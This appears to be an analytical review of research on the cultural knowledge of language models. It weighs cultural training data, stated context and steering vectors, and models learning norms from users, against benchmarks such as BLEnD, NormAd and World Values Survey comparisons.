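Sahu and colleagues trained versions of Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, to test whether a shortage of items causes bad answers, since counting the items can't show this. They evaluated the models mainly on two cultural benchmarks.

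*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests knowledge of daily life with 500 questions about food, sport, family, school, holidays and work, such as what preschool children usually have as a snack. People in 16 countries and regions answered the questions, and a model's short answer is correct if it matches one that the local respondents gave. When the benchmark came out, models averaged 79% on questions about the United States in English and 12% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. Some of that gap reflects weak Amharic, but GPT-4, the best model at the time, also scored 32 points higher on South Korea than on North Korea with both sets of questions in Korean, a difference that language can hardly explain.

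*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests judgement. It turns etiquette norms from 75 countries into 2,633 short stories and asks whether a character's behaviour is acceptable. In the story of the Egyptian plate, Michael finishes everything to show how much he enjoyed the meal, and the right answer is no. The model gets either the country's name, the country's name and a broad value such as respect for the host, or the exact rule. Two graduate students who had the exact rule answered 96% of the questions correctly, while the best models of 2024 stayed below 82%. With only the country's name, a model has to know the norm and also recognise that it applies.

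In their first experiment, Sahu and colleagues further trained a finished version of Tiny Aya on only the cultural items in a multilingual instruction set, about 475,000 of 3.1 million. In the second, they trained the unfinished base model on the whole set, with the labels added as markers. For instance, a request for a formal email to a boss in Korea would carry one marker for cultural dynamics and another for Korea. The markers came after the prompt and again before the answer. The researchers randomly left them out in much of the data so that the model would learn to manage without them in the prompt. They compared this model with one trained on the same data without markers.

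| Benchmark | What it tests | Training on the cultural subset | Adding markers to all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd | Judging behaviour | 70.8 → 71.0 | 65.4 → 73.4 |
| BLEnD | Facts about daily life | 32.8 → 32.0 | 30.0 → 29.0 |
| MGSM | Mathematics | 60.1 → 55.1 | 55.1 → 55.1 |
| Global MMLU | General knowledge | 53.5 → 51.9 | 44.9 → 47.2 |
| BBQ | Resisting stereotypes | 67.0 → 67.0 | 41.3 → 47.3 |

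More cultural training barely improved the model's cultural performance and made it worse at mathematics. This is weak evidence against the data-first view because the cultural subset contained little new information. Most of it was machine-translated from English prompts, so it consisted largely of American-made questions in 67 languages. Sahu and colleagues note that earlier studies got better results with data that people had gathered specifically for its cultural content.

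The markers contained no new facts about daily life either, so the score on BLEnD didn't improve, but the score on NormAd rose by 8 points. The simplest explanation is that the model learned to identify the country and type of situation in a question before answering, and so made better use of what it already knew. If so, the most successful experiment in *The Culture Funnel* is evidence for organising cultural data well, but provides little evidence about whether models need more of it.

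The 8-point gain is uncertain. It comes from questions in many languages that the model answered straight away. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step first, the markers lowered its score from 68.6 to 64.7. A model that already reasons about the situation has less use for a label, which fits the explanation above but doesn't explain why the label would hurt. The version with markers still had the best overall score (73.4 without reasoning, against a best of 68.6 without markers), but every figure comes from a single run. The tagger's instructions also used items from NormAd and BBQ, the two benchmarks that improved most, as examples of its categories. This didn't give Tiny Aya any answers, but it may have made the labels unusually well suited to the tests.

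The disappointing gain of 0.2 points for the cultural subset also depends on the set-up, and was the smallest across four set-ups. With questions in English and no step-by-step reasoning, the same training raised the NormAd score by 3.4 points.

Neither experiment tests the claim in the paper's subtitle, that nobody can align what isn't in the data. A direct test would choose a culture that is nearly absent from a model's training data, then train one copy of the model on a substantial amount of text by members of that culture and a second copy on the same amount of unrelated text. If only the first copy improved, and no amount of prompting brought the second up to its level, the claim would have strong support. The closest thing to such a test is the history of models built for one region.

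### Do regional models know their region better?

AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They gave each model the profiles of real respondents in Egypt and the United States, including age, sex, region and social class, and asked it 30 questions from the World Values Survey. They scored each model on how closely its answers matched those of the person it was imitating, with partial credit for near misses.

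Comparing two of the four models shows the effect of further training. LLaMA-2 had learned mostly from English text, and AceGPT was the same model after further training on Arabic and English. With questions in Arabic, the further training raised the match with Egyptians from 44.7% to 49.5%, so the model apparently learned something about Egypt from the Arabic text. But with questions in English, the match with Americans fell considerably, from 63.9% to 54.6%. The result for English questions about Egypt was mixed. The score fell slightly with partial credit and rose without it.

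AlKhamissi and colleagues also expected a more balanced mix of languages in the training data to help, but the model with the most even mix, mT0-XXL, was on average the furthest of the four from the Egyptian respondents. It also matched American respondents better when prompted in Arabic than in English. Because mT0-XXL differed from the other models in design as well, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the language mix. The models are also several generations old, and survey answers are an unreliable proxy for culture.

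Models trained from the start for a particular region have a better record. In the original *BLEnD* tests, the Chinese model Qwen1.5 did best on China, and HyperCLOVA X, from the Korean company Naver, beat GPT-4 on North Korea. Chen and colleagues compared two small models of equal size on French questions, and the one built around French scored 13.1, while the general one scored 3.6. They rightly present this as a trend, not a controlled experiment, since the two models differ in much besides their French.

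A larger comparison tries to separate knowledge of a culture from skill in its language. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tested about 80 models in 13 languages. They estimated each model's ability on a scale that allows for the difficulty of the questions. The probability of a correct answer is σ(*θ* − *b*), where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. They then calculated

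*knowledge gap* = (*θ* local − *θ* English, on cultural questions) − (*θ* local − *θ* English, on general questions).

The second bracket measures how much worse a model is in the local language in general. Subtracting it leaves any advantage the language has specifically for local culture. Chinese models had a gap of 1.44 in Chinese, against 0.74 for all other models. The difference of 0.70 roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer. Models from the United Arab Emirates had a similar lead in Arabic (1.25 against 0.65), and French models had a smaller one in French. Two models classed as European showed no such lead across French, Polish, Dutch and Greek.

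Results were mixed for models that developers had later adapted to a language. Two Greek models and a Polish one had larger gaps than general models in the same language, by 0.32 to 0.44, while a Persian model and a later version of AceGPT had slightly smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues infer that adaptation added cultural knowledge in Greek and Polish but mainly improved the language in Persian and Arabic. This inference is slightly hasty, because the gap compares two ways of asking and would also grow if a model got worse at answering questions about Greece in English. Their broader conclusion, that models often have local knowledge hidden by their weak command of the language, fits the rival view that the problem is drawing knowledge out.

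The most discouraging evidence comes from India. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models for Indian users with six global ones. Several of the Indian models were adapted from global models, so they can be compared with their bases. On 46 multiple-choice questions about Indian customs, LLaMA-2 scored 57% and two adaptations of it scored 45% and 52%. Gemma scored 50% and an adaptation of it 53%. Sarvam-M, the strongest Indian model, scored 79%, and its base, a Mistral model, scored 81%. Changes of two or three points mean little with so few questions. Sarvam-M's drop on NormAd is harder to dismiss. On 29 stories set in India, with only the country's name as a guide, Mistral was right 61% of the time and Sarvam-M 35%, about what guessing would achieve. Sarvam-M did 4 points better than Mistral on American norms, so a general loss of ability to follow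 the test's format doesn't explain the drop.

Agarwal and colleagues also asked 115 Indians to write short pieces, some of them with automatic suggestions from Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. When people started writing about a favourite food or public figure, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian (pizza, sushi, Oprah Winfrey). It also suggested celebrating India's Independence Day with a barbecue. Telling the model that the user was Indian made all the first suggestions Indian, so the model contained the relevant facts, but its descriptions still read like a travel brochure.

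Agarwal and colleagues think this failure supports putting data first. They found that nearly all the models relied on instruction data that were either tiny or translated from English. Three learned largely from English instructions machine-translated into Indian languages. The developers may therefore have added Hindi but little about Indian culture, in which case the models' failure tells us little about what authentic Indian text would do. The researchers call this a hypothesis, and one model fits it badly. Krutrim-2, which an Indian company seems to have trained from scratch, still leaned towards American opinions. Its pretraining text may have been as Western as that of the other models, but outsiders can't tell unless developers publish what their models learn from.

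## The case for supplying context

GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan, where most are green. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, use this example to argue that models often hold cultural knowledge that they don't use. GPT-4o had evidently learned about Japanese pumpkins in training, so mentioning Japan was enough to correct its answer without more Japanese data. Japanese people often make the reverse mistake in English, calling pumpkins green although they know that American ones are orange.

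Sahu and colleagues rightly object that a prompt can only draw on what a model learned in training. But if the model has already learned a great deal, a sentence of context may help more than another million training items, and it costs almost nothing.

### The localization gap

To find out how much knowledge goes unused, Veselovsky and colleagues asked each question in both English and a local language (Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali), with and without an opening statement such as "I live in Turkey". The questions offered two answers, usually one from the country and one from the United States. Some asked which of two names the user was likely to have, or which of two cities they were likely to live in. Others were about food, drink, law and customs. OpenAI's o1-preview model wrote some of these, and the rest came from an existing test, CulturalBench, with country names removed.

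The *explicit–implicit localization gap* is

*gap* = *P*(local answer | stated context + question in English) − *P*(local answer | question in the local language alone)

where each *P* is the probability that the model gives the answer that fits the country. Across seven models, the gap was usually above 10 percentage points. The largest, 68 points, was for Bengali in Aya 8B, a model that its developers built to be multilingual. Larger models did better. The average gap was 35 points for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and 22 for the 27-billion version, and it fell from 37 to 20 between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1.

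This formula changes the language as well as the context, so a model that reads Bengali badly would show a large gap even if it made perfect use of every cue. A further experiment largely rules this out. The researchers put the name of a local dish, currency, city or object in front of the local-language question (for Turkey, "baklava", "lira", "Istanbul" or "nazar", an amulet against the evil eye). The gap became much smaller for every model and language. One word can't improve a model's Bengali, so most of the gap must have come from the lack of a cue. Since "baklava" is only indirect evidence of where the user lives, a cue apparently doesn't have to be explicit to work, provided it is strong enough.

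The size of the gap depends heavily on the questions, though. Choosing Istanbul over Chicago after the prompt "I live in Turkey" takes only basic geography. When given no context, GPT-4o also declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions. These refusals count as failures to localize, even though it is reasonable not to guess where a stranger lives.

It is also doubtful that models simply default to American answers. Given the questions in English with no context, Gemma 2 9B chose the American answer only 60% of the time. Adding "I live in the United States" raised this to 90%. With five options from five countries and no context, it chose the American one just 22% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. On these questions, the small model seems to have been guessing more than defaulting to American answers.

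### Activation patching and steering vectors

Veselovsky and colleagues also tried to find where in Gemma 2 9B an answer becomes local. A language model processes text through layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *Activation patching* copies activations from one run of the model into another to see what information they carry.

Suppose the *target* prompt is in English and asks for a common name "here", with the options (1) George and (2) Sergey. The model answers 1. The *source* prompt is the same question in Russian, with the options labelled A and B. The researchers ran the source prompt and saved the activations *h* at its last token after layer *j*. They then ran the target prompt and overwrote its own activations at the same point:

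*h*(*j*, target) ← *h*(*j*, source)

Changing the labels makes the result easy to interpret. If the model still answers 1, the copied numbers had no effect. If it answers B, they contained the finished answer from the Russian run. If it answers 2, they contained something like "this is about Russia", which the model used to choose among the English prompt's options.

Copying at early layers changed little, and copying at late layers carried over the finished answer. Copying at the layers in between, roughly 23 to 30, sharply raised the probability of answering 2. The same layers mattered when the source prompt stated the country outright, and the effect was stronger. So the language of a prompt and a statement about the user seem to work through the same part of the model, but the language gives a weaker signal.

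If the model represents "this is about Russia" at those layers, it should be possible to add that signal by hand. A *steering vector* is a direction added to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour without changing the prompt. The researchers calculated one for each country by subtraction:

*v* = (average *h* for prompts with "I live in Turkey") − (average *h* for the same prompts without it)

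While the model wrote its answer, they added a multiple of this vector at one layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The researchers tried values of *α* from −2 to 2, and 2 usually worked best. Subtracting the vector made the answers more American. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B gave the local answer. It gives a range for steering because the researchers built the vectors in three ways.

| Questions | No stated context | Steered | Stated context |
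|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 67–80% | 100% |
| Names | 61% | 72–75% | 91% |
| Customs, written by o1-preview | 56% | 61–64% | 79% |
| CulturalBench | 75% | 77–78% | 86% |

Steering closed a little under half of the gap for names, and between a sixth and a third for the two sets of questions about customs and daily life. These figures slightly overstate the effect, because the researchers chose the best layer and *α* after trying many.

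A vector made only from questions about names also worked on the other kinds of question, so it must carry something more general than a list of Turkish names. It might carry only "choose the answer that isn't American", which would be enough to do well when one of two options is always American. The five-option test helps to settle this, because avoiding the American answer and guessing among the other four would score 25%. The researchers averaged the vectors of the other countries and applied the result to prompts in a language that had not contributed to it. The score rose from 29% to 57% in Russian and from 29% to 44% in Turkish, both well above 25%. In French it reached only 29%, which proves little. Stating the country gave scores between 84% and 91%.

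Steering can also produce answers from the wrong culture. When the researchers applied the Turkish vector and asked in English for a traditional dance, the model described the dabke, which it placed in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. For a "local dish", it gave a recipe for a Syrian dip. With the vector for Bangladesh, it described a classical dance from Tamil Nadu, in the far south of India. These are single examples, but they suggest that a vector can steer the model toward a region without steering it to the right country.

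### The cost of stating a country

Stating the country gives the most accurate answers, but it also makes open-ended writing more uniform. Veselovsky and colleagues gave five models 24 requests, such as a bedtime story or an invented holiday, and collected 30 responses to each. They measured how similar the responses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Stating the country raised the average similarity from 0.337 to 0.368 in Gemma 2 9B. The rise in GPT-4o, from 0.317 to 0.324, could easily be chance. Some increase is harmless, because thirty stories set in Turkey will have more in common than thirty stories that could be set anywhere.

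Stereotyping is the more serious drawback. GPT-4o judged which of two responses was more stereotyped. Turkish responses from Gemma 2 9B scored 0.22 for stereotyping when the prompt stated the country, 0.10 when the researchers steered the model instead, and almost zero when the prompt's language was the only cue. Steering also produced less stereotyped responses than stating the country in Bengali, Russian and English, but more stereotyped ones in French. GPT-4o judged the steered responses more faithful to the culture in every language except Turkish. No readers from these cultures checked its judgments, and a language model may share the stereotypes it is supposed to detect.

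In the version of their paper published in July 2026, Veselovsky and colleagues call the conflict between accuracy and diversity "fundamental". That may be too strong, since how severe it is depends on how the prompt introduces the person. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared several ways of asking five open models to speak as members of 15 demographic groups. Introducing the person through an interview, or by a name instead of a label, helped reduce stereotyping, but the models still portrayed marginalized groups poorly.

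### Cultural prompting on surveys

*Cultural prompting* means telling a model which culture to answer from or for. Most tests of it use surveys of values. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) describes an influential early test by Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024). They asked five GPT models ten questions from the World Values Survey, in English, telling each model to answer first as an average human being and then as one born and living in a particular country. When no country was named, the answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country usually brought newer models' answers closer to those of its people, but sometimes it had no effect or made the match worse.

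*LLMs and Cultural Values* tested 10 models in 11 languages, using a total of 63 questions from the World Values Survey and a questionnaire by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores national cultures on six dimensions, such as individualism. For each question, the study correlated the models' answers for the 11 countries with the answers of people there.

| Prompt | World Values Survey | Hofstede's scores |
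|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Local language, "a Turkish person" | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| English, "a Turkish person" | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Changing the prompt's language moved the answers about as much as naming a nationality did, but mostly in directions unrelated to real differences between countries. It also seems to have obscured the effect of naming a nationality, since that worked better in English. But language alone can sometimes shift models' answers the way it shifts people's. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* found that models rated the same case of depression as more severe in English than in Chinese, and more often recommended a therapist. An earlier study found the same pattern in people.

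The models' answers also had a persistent bias that the correlation of 0.44 does not capture. They moved in the right direction, but from a starting point that was far off for most countries. *LLMs and Cultural Values* therefore also compared the whole pattern of answers to 23 questions within each country. When the models answered in English as Indians, their answers correlated at 0.20 with those of real Indians and 0.67 with those of Germans. When they answered as Chinese people, the correlations were 0.43 with the Chinese and 0.75 with Germans. Egypt was an exception (0.48 with Egyptians, 0.39 with Germans). Overall, the models stayed close to the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, whichever company had made them.

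Some of the answers were also caricatures. When Gemini spoke as a Dutch person, it said it wanted to lead bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories. Llama sometimes opened with "Comrade" when speaking as a Russian.

Cultural prompting can also fail for a well-documented country. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models Hofstede's questionnaire, with and without instructions to answer for one of six countries, and added up each model's distance from the country's real scores. The instructions brought seven of the eight models closer overall. But prompting for France raised the models' combined distance from France by nearly 14%, from 1,310 to 1,489, and lowered their distance from the United States from 1,028 to 909. Every model prompted for France ended up closer to the United States than to France.

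One possible reason is that the models gave democracies low scores for "power distance", the acceptance of unequal power. If so, they applied a generalization about Western democracies to France, which doesn't fit it. Hofstede's score for France is high (68, against 40 for the United States).

However, the size of the failure is uncertain. Hofstede's formulas include a constant for each score, and the constants behind the published country scores are unknown. *LLMs and Cultural Values* concludes that absolute scores therefore cannot be compared, so it uses only correlations. Luther and Brown chose constants that put the middle of each scale at 50 and measured absolute distances. Different constants would give different distances and could change whether a prompt seems to help.

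Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested newer models and compared several ways of naming a country. They used 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of country and language. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the answers to those of real respondents than the plain question in English did. A negative number means the prompt made the match worse. Without any of these prompts, the distance was between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

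| Prompt (translated where needed) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from Jordan" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from Jordan" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Telling GPT-5.4 "I am from Jordan" removed about 2% of the distance, while asking it for a prediction removed about 21%. This is good evidence that the model had information about people's values that it didn't use when a user only mentioned a country. Whether a user's nationality should change the answer to such a question at all is a separate matter. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable because each model gave a single answer, which can't match a population that splits 60 to 40.

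Most of the gains came in a few subjects. All four models adjusted best on religion, for instance on the importance of God. They did badly on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 overestimated Indians' trust and missed the unusually high trust in China. They also improved more for Jordan, Egypt and India than for Britain, Canada and the United States, where they needed smaller, more specific adjustments. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models handle large, well-known contrasts more easily than fine ones. Prompting the large general models also worked better than using small regional ones. When asked to predict Arab respondents' answers, Jais, an Arabic model, moved slightly further from them, while all four general models moved closer.

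### When irrelevant changes move the answers too

Trivial changes to a prompt can shift a model's answers, so a shift after adding "I live in Turkey" may have nothing to do with Turkey. Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* by giving four models cues that should matter for culture and cues that shouldn't. The questions came from cultural tests and from tests where culture should make no difference, such as general knowledge. The answers of every model except GPT-4 varied significantly on both kinds of test. If a cue also changes a model's answers about general knowledge, a change in its answers about etiquette is poor evidence that it understood the cue.

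*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) found that irrelevant additions to the prompt changed the models' ratings substantially, sometimes more than demographic details did. But these changes showed no pattern, while changes after demographic details were more systematic. A test of cultural prompting therefore has to check whether answers move towards those of the target group, as Wedgwood and colleagues did, and not just whether they change.

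Newer models seem less erratic. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (2026) asked more than thirty models the same questions about values in several languages, varying the order of the answers and the symbols labelling them. Larger, instruction-tuned models were more consistent overall. All the consistent models still answered differently in different languages, but only on certain questions. So the placebo objection was a good reason to distrust the early results, but a weaker one to distrust recent results that control for format.

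The objection does little to weaken the gap study by Veselovsky and colleagues, because the study scores whether an answer fits the stated country. An irrelevant sentence might change many answers, but it would hardly make 91% of them correct.

### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A wrong answer can mean that the model never learned the fact or that it failed to use it. The results for Gemma 2 9B allow a rough estimate of each. Suppose that the model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. With two options it gets half of its guesses right, so

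score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, and therefore *k* = 2 × score − 1.

Applying this to the scores with and without a stated country splits the questions into three groups. The groups exclude city questions because they test little except geography.

| Questions | Known and used without a stated country | Used only when the country is stated | Missing even then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 21% | 60% | 18% |
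| Customs, written by o1-preview | 11% | 46% | 43% |
| CulturalBench | 50% | 22% | 28% |

Far more knowledge was unused than missing for names, while the two were about equal for customs and daily life. Both views are therefore right about part of the problem, at least for a small model.

The estimates are crude, partly because a model that leans towards American answers isn't guessing evenly. Some of the knowledge that seems to be missing may instead reflect errors in the answer key, since o1-preview wrote one set of questions. The form of the task can also lower a score. Pandey, Saha and Choudhury point out in *To Generate or Discriminate?* that producing a culturally suitable answer is harder than recognising one, so a model that writes a clichéd Turkish story may know more about Turkey than the story suggests.

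Some of the "unused" knowledge isn't really a failure of the model either. The test accepts only the answer for France to a question in French, and only the answer for Bangladesh to one in Bengali, although tens of millions of Indians speak Bengali too. When several countries share a language, even a model with perfect knowledge of all of them would need to be told which one the user lives in. This is the strongest practical argument for supplying context, because no amount of cultural training data would provide that fact.

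For small cultures, much more of the relevant knowledge is probably missing from models rather than present but unused. Veselovsky and colleagues covered only English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, which all have plenty of text online. For many other languages, most of the relevant knowledge may be absent. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites a review of more than 1,800 training datasets in which creators from Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2% of the total. A test that offers a choice between a local answer and an American one also requires little knowledge. A model needs only a vague idea of Russia to prefer Sergey to Bill. It would need to know much more to distinguish the wedding customs of two neighbouring Russian regions, and telling it the country wouldn't help.

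A cue such as "I live in Turkey" contains no information about Turkish customs. It works when the model has already learned the custom and the rest of the prompt leaves the country in doubt. It adds little when the language and subject already make the country obvious, and it can do harm when the model has learned a caricature of the country, as seems to have happened with France. If the model learned nothing about a community in training, naming that community doesn't help, and the model may fall back on a neighbouring culture it learned more about.

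A retrieved document or the user's own description can supply a custom missing from the training data, but only if someone has written the document or the user knows the custom well enough to explain it. A woman who has just married into another culture and asks how to decline her aunt's invitation politely can say where she lives, but she can't explain the custom because that is what she is asking about.

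## The case for learning from the user

Saha and colleagues think that a model should find out what it doesn't know about a user's culture by talking with the user. Almost any combination of traits can define a culture, so no training set can cover them all, and cultures keep changing after training ends. Passing a test on fifty cultures shows only that a model knows those fifty. Saha and colleagues conclude that a model mainly needs *meta-cultural competence*, the ability to notice that a user's culture differs from what it has learned and to learn about it quickly. They borrow the term from the linguist Farzad Sharifian, who applied it to people.

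### The Multi-Pair Octopus Test

Their argument extends a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. A storm strands two pairs of friends on two islands, separating each pair. The friends find an old telegraph and chat through an undersea cable, one pair at a time. Each pair has its own shared past and way of writing. A hyperintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about life on land, but it is very good at spotting patterns, and eventually it can predict how each friend will reply. It then cuts the cable and answers for everyone on the second island, and nobody on the first island notices.

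Another shipwreck strands a third pair, again one on each island. A3, on the first island, asks to talk to her friend B3. The octopus has never seen these two talk. The pairs stand for cultures and the octopus for a language model. Saha and colleagues consider four things the octopus could do.

The octopus could say that B3 isn't there, but to choose this deliberately, it would have to understand what was happening on land, which it can't. A chatbot that did the same would be turning away whole groups of people.

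It could answer as B3 in the style of the friends it already knows. A3 would soon find the replies odd and might think the shipwreck had affected B3's mind. Saha and colleagues compare this to how models make more things up about under-represented cultures, whose members then have to adapt to the model's style. As more pairs arrive, more islanders get odd replies, until they can only conclude that the cable has been tampered with.

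The octopus could reconnect the cable at fixed times, listen for a while, and cut it again. This is better, but newcomers can arrive while the cable is cut. Saha and colleagues place most current work in this category, including fine-tuning on cultural datasets.

Or the octopus could keep the conversation going while it watches for signs that its patterns no longer fit, and reconnect the cable only when it needs to learn. Saha and colleagues prefer this strategy because the octopus learns about each pair when that pair turns up, so nobody has to list the cultures in advance.

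The story fits chatbots badly at the point where the octopus learns. The octopus listens to A3 talk to the real B3, but a chatbot has only the user, who came for help and not to give lessons. The octopus must also hide its ignorance or the islanders will catch it, whereas a chatbot can admit that it doesn't know something. One of the abilities that Saha and colleagues go on to require consists mostly of admitting this.

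### Measuring awareness of variation

They divide meta-cultural competence into two abilities. *Variational awareness* means representing the different forms a practice can take and estimating roughly how likely each one is. *Explication and negotiation* means telling the user what the system understands and what it may be missing, then getting the missing information with as little user input as possible. The model has to learn variational awareness in training, while explication and negotiation depend on the whole system, including its interface.

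Their example of awareness is driving. About two-thirds of countries drive on the right. If a user asks which side people drive on without naming a country, an aware model should be unsure, and if the user names Kenya, it should be confident. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*d*) log₂ *p*(*d*)

where *p*(*d*) is the probability that the model gives to answer *d*. A split of two-thirds to one-third gives 0.92, and complete certainty gives 0. The proposed score is

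Δ = the average, over countries, of [*H* with no country named − *H* with the country named].

A positive Δ means naming a country makes the model more certain. Saha and colleagues look only at the direction of the change because they want to measure awareness separately from knowledge. To match the true size of every change, a model would need to know each country's convention.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, with 25 questions about everyday life in China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States. Naming the country made the model more certain on 48% of the questions for India and the United States, the highest share, and on only 24% for Iran. The average Δ was negative for every country except the United States. Δ is negative when a model is confident by default and becomes less certain once a country is named. For instance, a model might give "right" a 99% probability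 with no country named (*H* = 0.08) but give "left" only 60% for Kenya (*H* = 0.97). Awareness also didn't track accuracy, as the United States had the highest Δ but the fewest correct answers (36%).

The score treats a model that is confidently wrong about Kenya the same as one that is confidently right. A bigger difficulty is that the researchers knew which detail to leave out of the question, while in a real conversation the model has to notice for itself that a detail is missing. A model can be unsure between left and right because it has learned that both exist. If it had never come across the idea that a clean plate might offend a host, it would have no reason to be unsure about finishing the meal. Knowing that customs vary is therefore also cultural knowledge, though of a more general kind. Learning that refusals to elders differ between cultures takes much less data than learning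 how people in each culture refuse them.

Saha and colleagues suggest building awareness through lifelong learning, in which a model keeps updating after its release. They also point out that a model's uncertainty may not show in its output, since it usually gives only its most probable answer. They leave open how to test explication and negotiation.

### Do models ask?

The position rests mainly on argument so far. *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues, 2026) describes obtaining missing cultural information before answering as "currently understudied". The closest experiments either study how models ask users questions, using tasks with little cultural content, or study cultural tasks in which models ask few questions.

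Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Some, such as when a television series started, had answers that depended on a country the question didn't name. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models spotted well over half of the ambiguous ones, though many also called clear questions ambiguous. But when the models were given the questions to answer, even those that asked most often sought clarification only about 5% of the time. Adding retrieved documents made them ask even less, so supplying context through retrieval may discourage models from seeking it from the user. All ten models are now old (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the best), and newer ones may ask more.

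Telling a model to ask questions doesn't reliably help either. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) had 21 models question simulated users who had hidden preferences about explanations, such as how much jargon to use. In 61 of 210 model-task combinations (29%), the final answer suited the user worse than an answer given without asking questions. The models could ask up to five questions but averaged about one and a half, and those that asked more tended to do better. When the researchers fixed the number at two, four or eight, asking helped with social reasoning but hurt in mathematics and science. Requests about manners are probably closer to the social tasks, which is mildly encouraging for the work of Saha and colleagues.

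Interviews show that asking the user a question could prevent some culturally misaligned advice, but not all of it. In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026), ChatGPT advised an Asian participant to open up to a friend. The participant objected that this "assumes a culture where mental health is easy to talk about". One question might have prevented that advice. Another participant had already explained that their burnout was tied to their parents' sacrifices and the duty to make them proud, but ChatGPT made poor use of this information and still recommended "self-care".

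Asking can also be rude, so a model needs some cultural knowledge to do it well. *CCBENCH* (2026), a test built on health queries, includes users who expect a personal connection before discussing medical matters. It also covers *whakamā*, a Māori term for modesty or diffidence, which can make a user reluctant to ask anything unprompted. The chatbot has to check that such a user understands, and starting with a brisk list of questions about their background would be a mistake.

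### Learning from reactions

People learn many norms without asking, by watching others and noticing when they have offended someone. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether models can do this. Each model was placed in a simulated café, shop or similar space where the community enforced a hidden rule, for example about the shape of a queue. The 50 rules were arbitrary, so no model could have learned them in training. The model had 200 steps to work out the rule from how others behaved and from a red cross that appeared on anyone who broke it. It then had to complete new tasks without breaking the rule.

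Claude Opus 5 did this 55.3% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 44.0%. When told the rule, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 90.7% of the time, so it could usually follow a rule but often failed to discover one. This favours asking for the rule over inferring it from observation, provided somebody can state it.

The models learned mostly from their own mistakes. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that nobody could move within six squares of a member of another group. It saw other people make 173 such moves without penalty, but dropped the guess only when it was penalized itself. In family life, learning this way would mean offending an aunt to find out what offends her, and a chatbot might not learn even then, because it never sees her reaction.

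Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, used real norms from five countries. A small model chatted with a larger one that played, for example, a Japanese host. The small model had a goal, such as getting a favor from the host, that it could achieve only by following an unstated norm. A judge scored each conversation 1 for following the norm, 0 for partly following it and −1 for breaking it. In the most successful set-up, the small model wrote down its guesses about which norms had applied and used these notes in later conversations. The table gives average scores for the best learner, Gemma4-E4B.

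| Culture | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| France | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| China | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Japan | −0.05 | 0.23 |

The notes helped everywhere, and most in Japan and China, where the model had started worst. But it still did worse in Japan with notes than in New Zealand without them. The New Zealand scenarios may be easier, but we would also expect this pattern if learning adds to earlier knowledge without replacing it.

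A small trial used invented norms, such as showing special respect to children, so that the model could draw on almost no earlier knowledge. Over 15 scenarios, notes raised the score from −0.42 to −0.03, which is a large gain but still means that the model's successes and failures roughly cancel out.

The learner also saw the judge's score after each conversation and met the same scenarios again, which is help that a chatbot rarely gets. On new scenarios its notes still helped, but the gain fell to 0.12. Good notes weren't enough on their own. The smaller Gemma model's notes were about as close to the real norms as the larger one's, but it scored only 0.16 with them, while the larger model scored 0.34. The two Qwen models also wrote similar notes, but their scores hardly differed.

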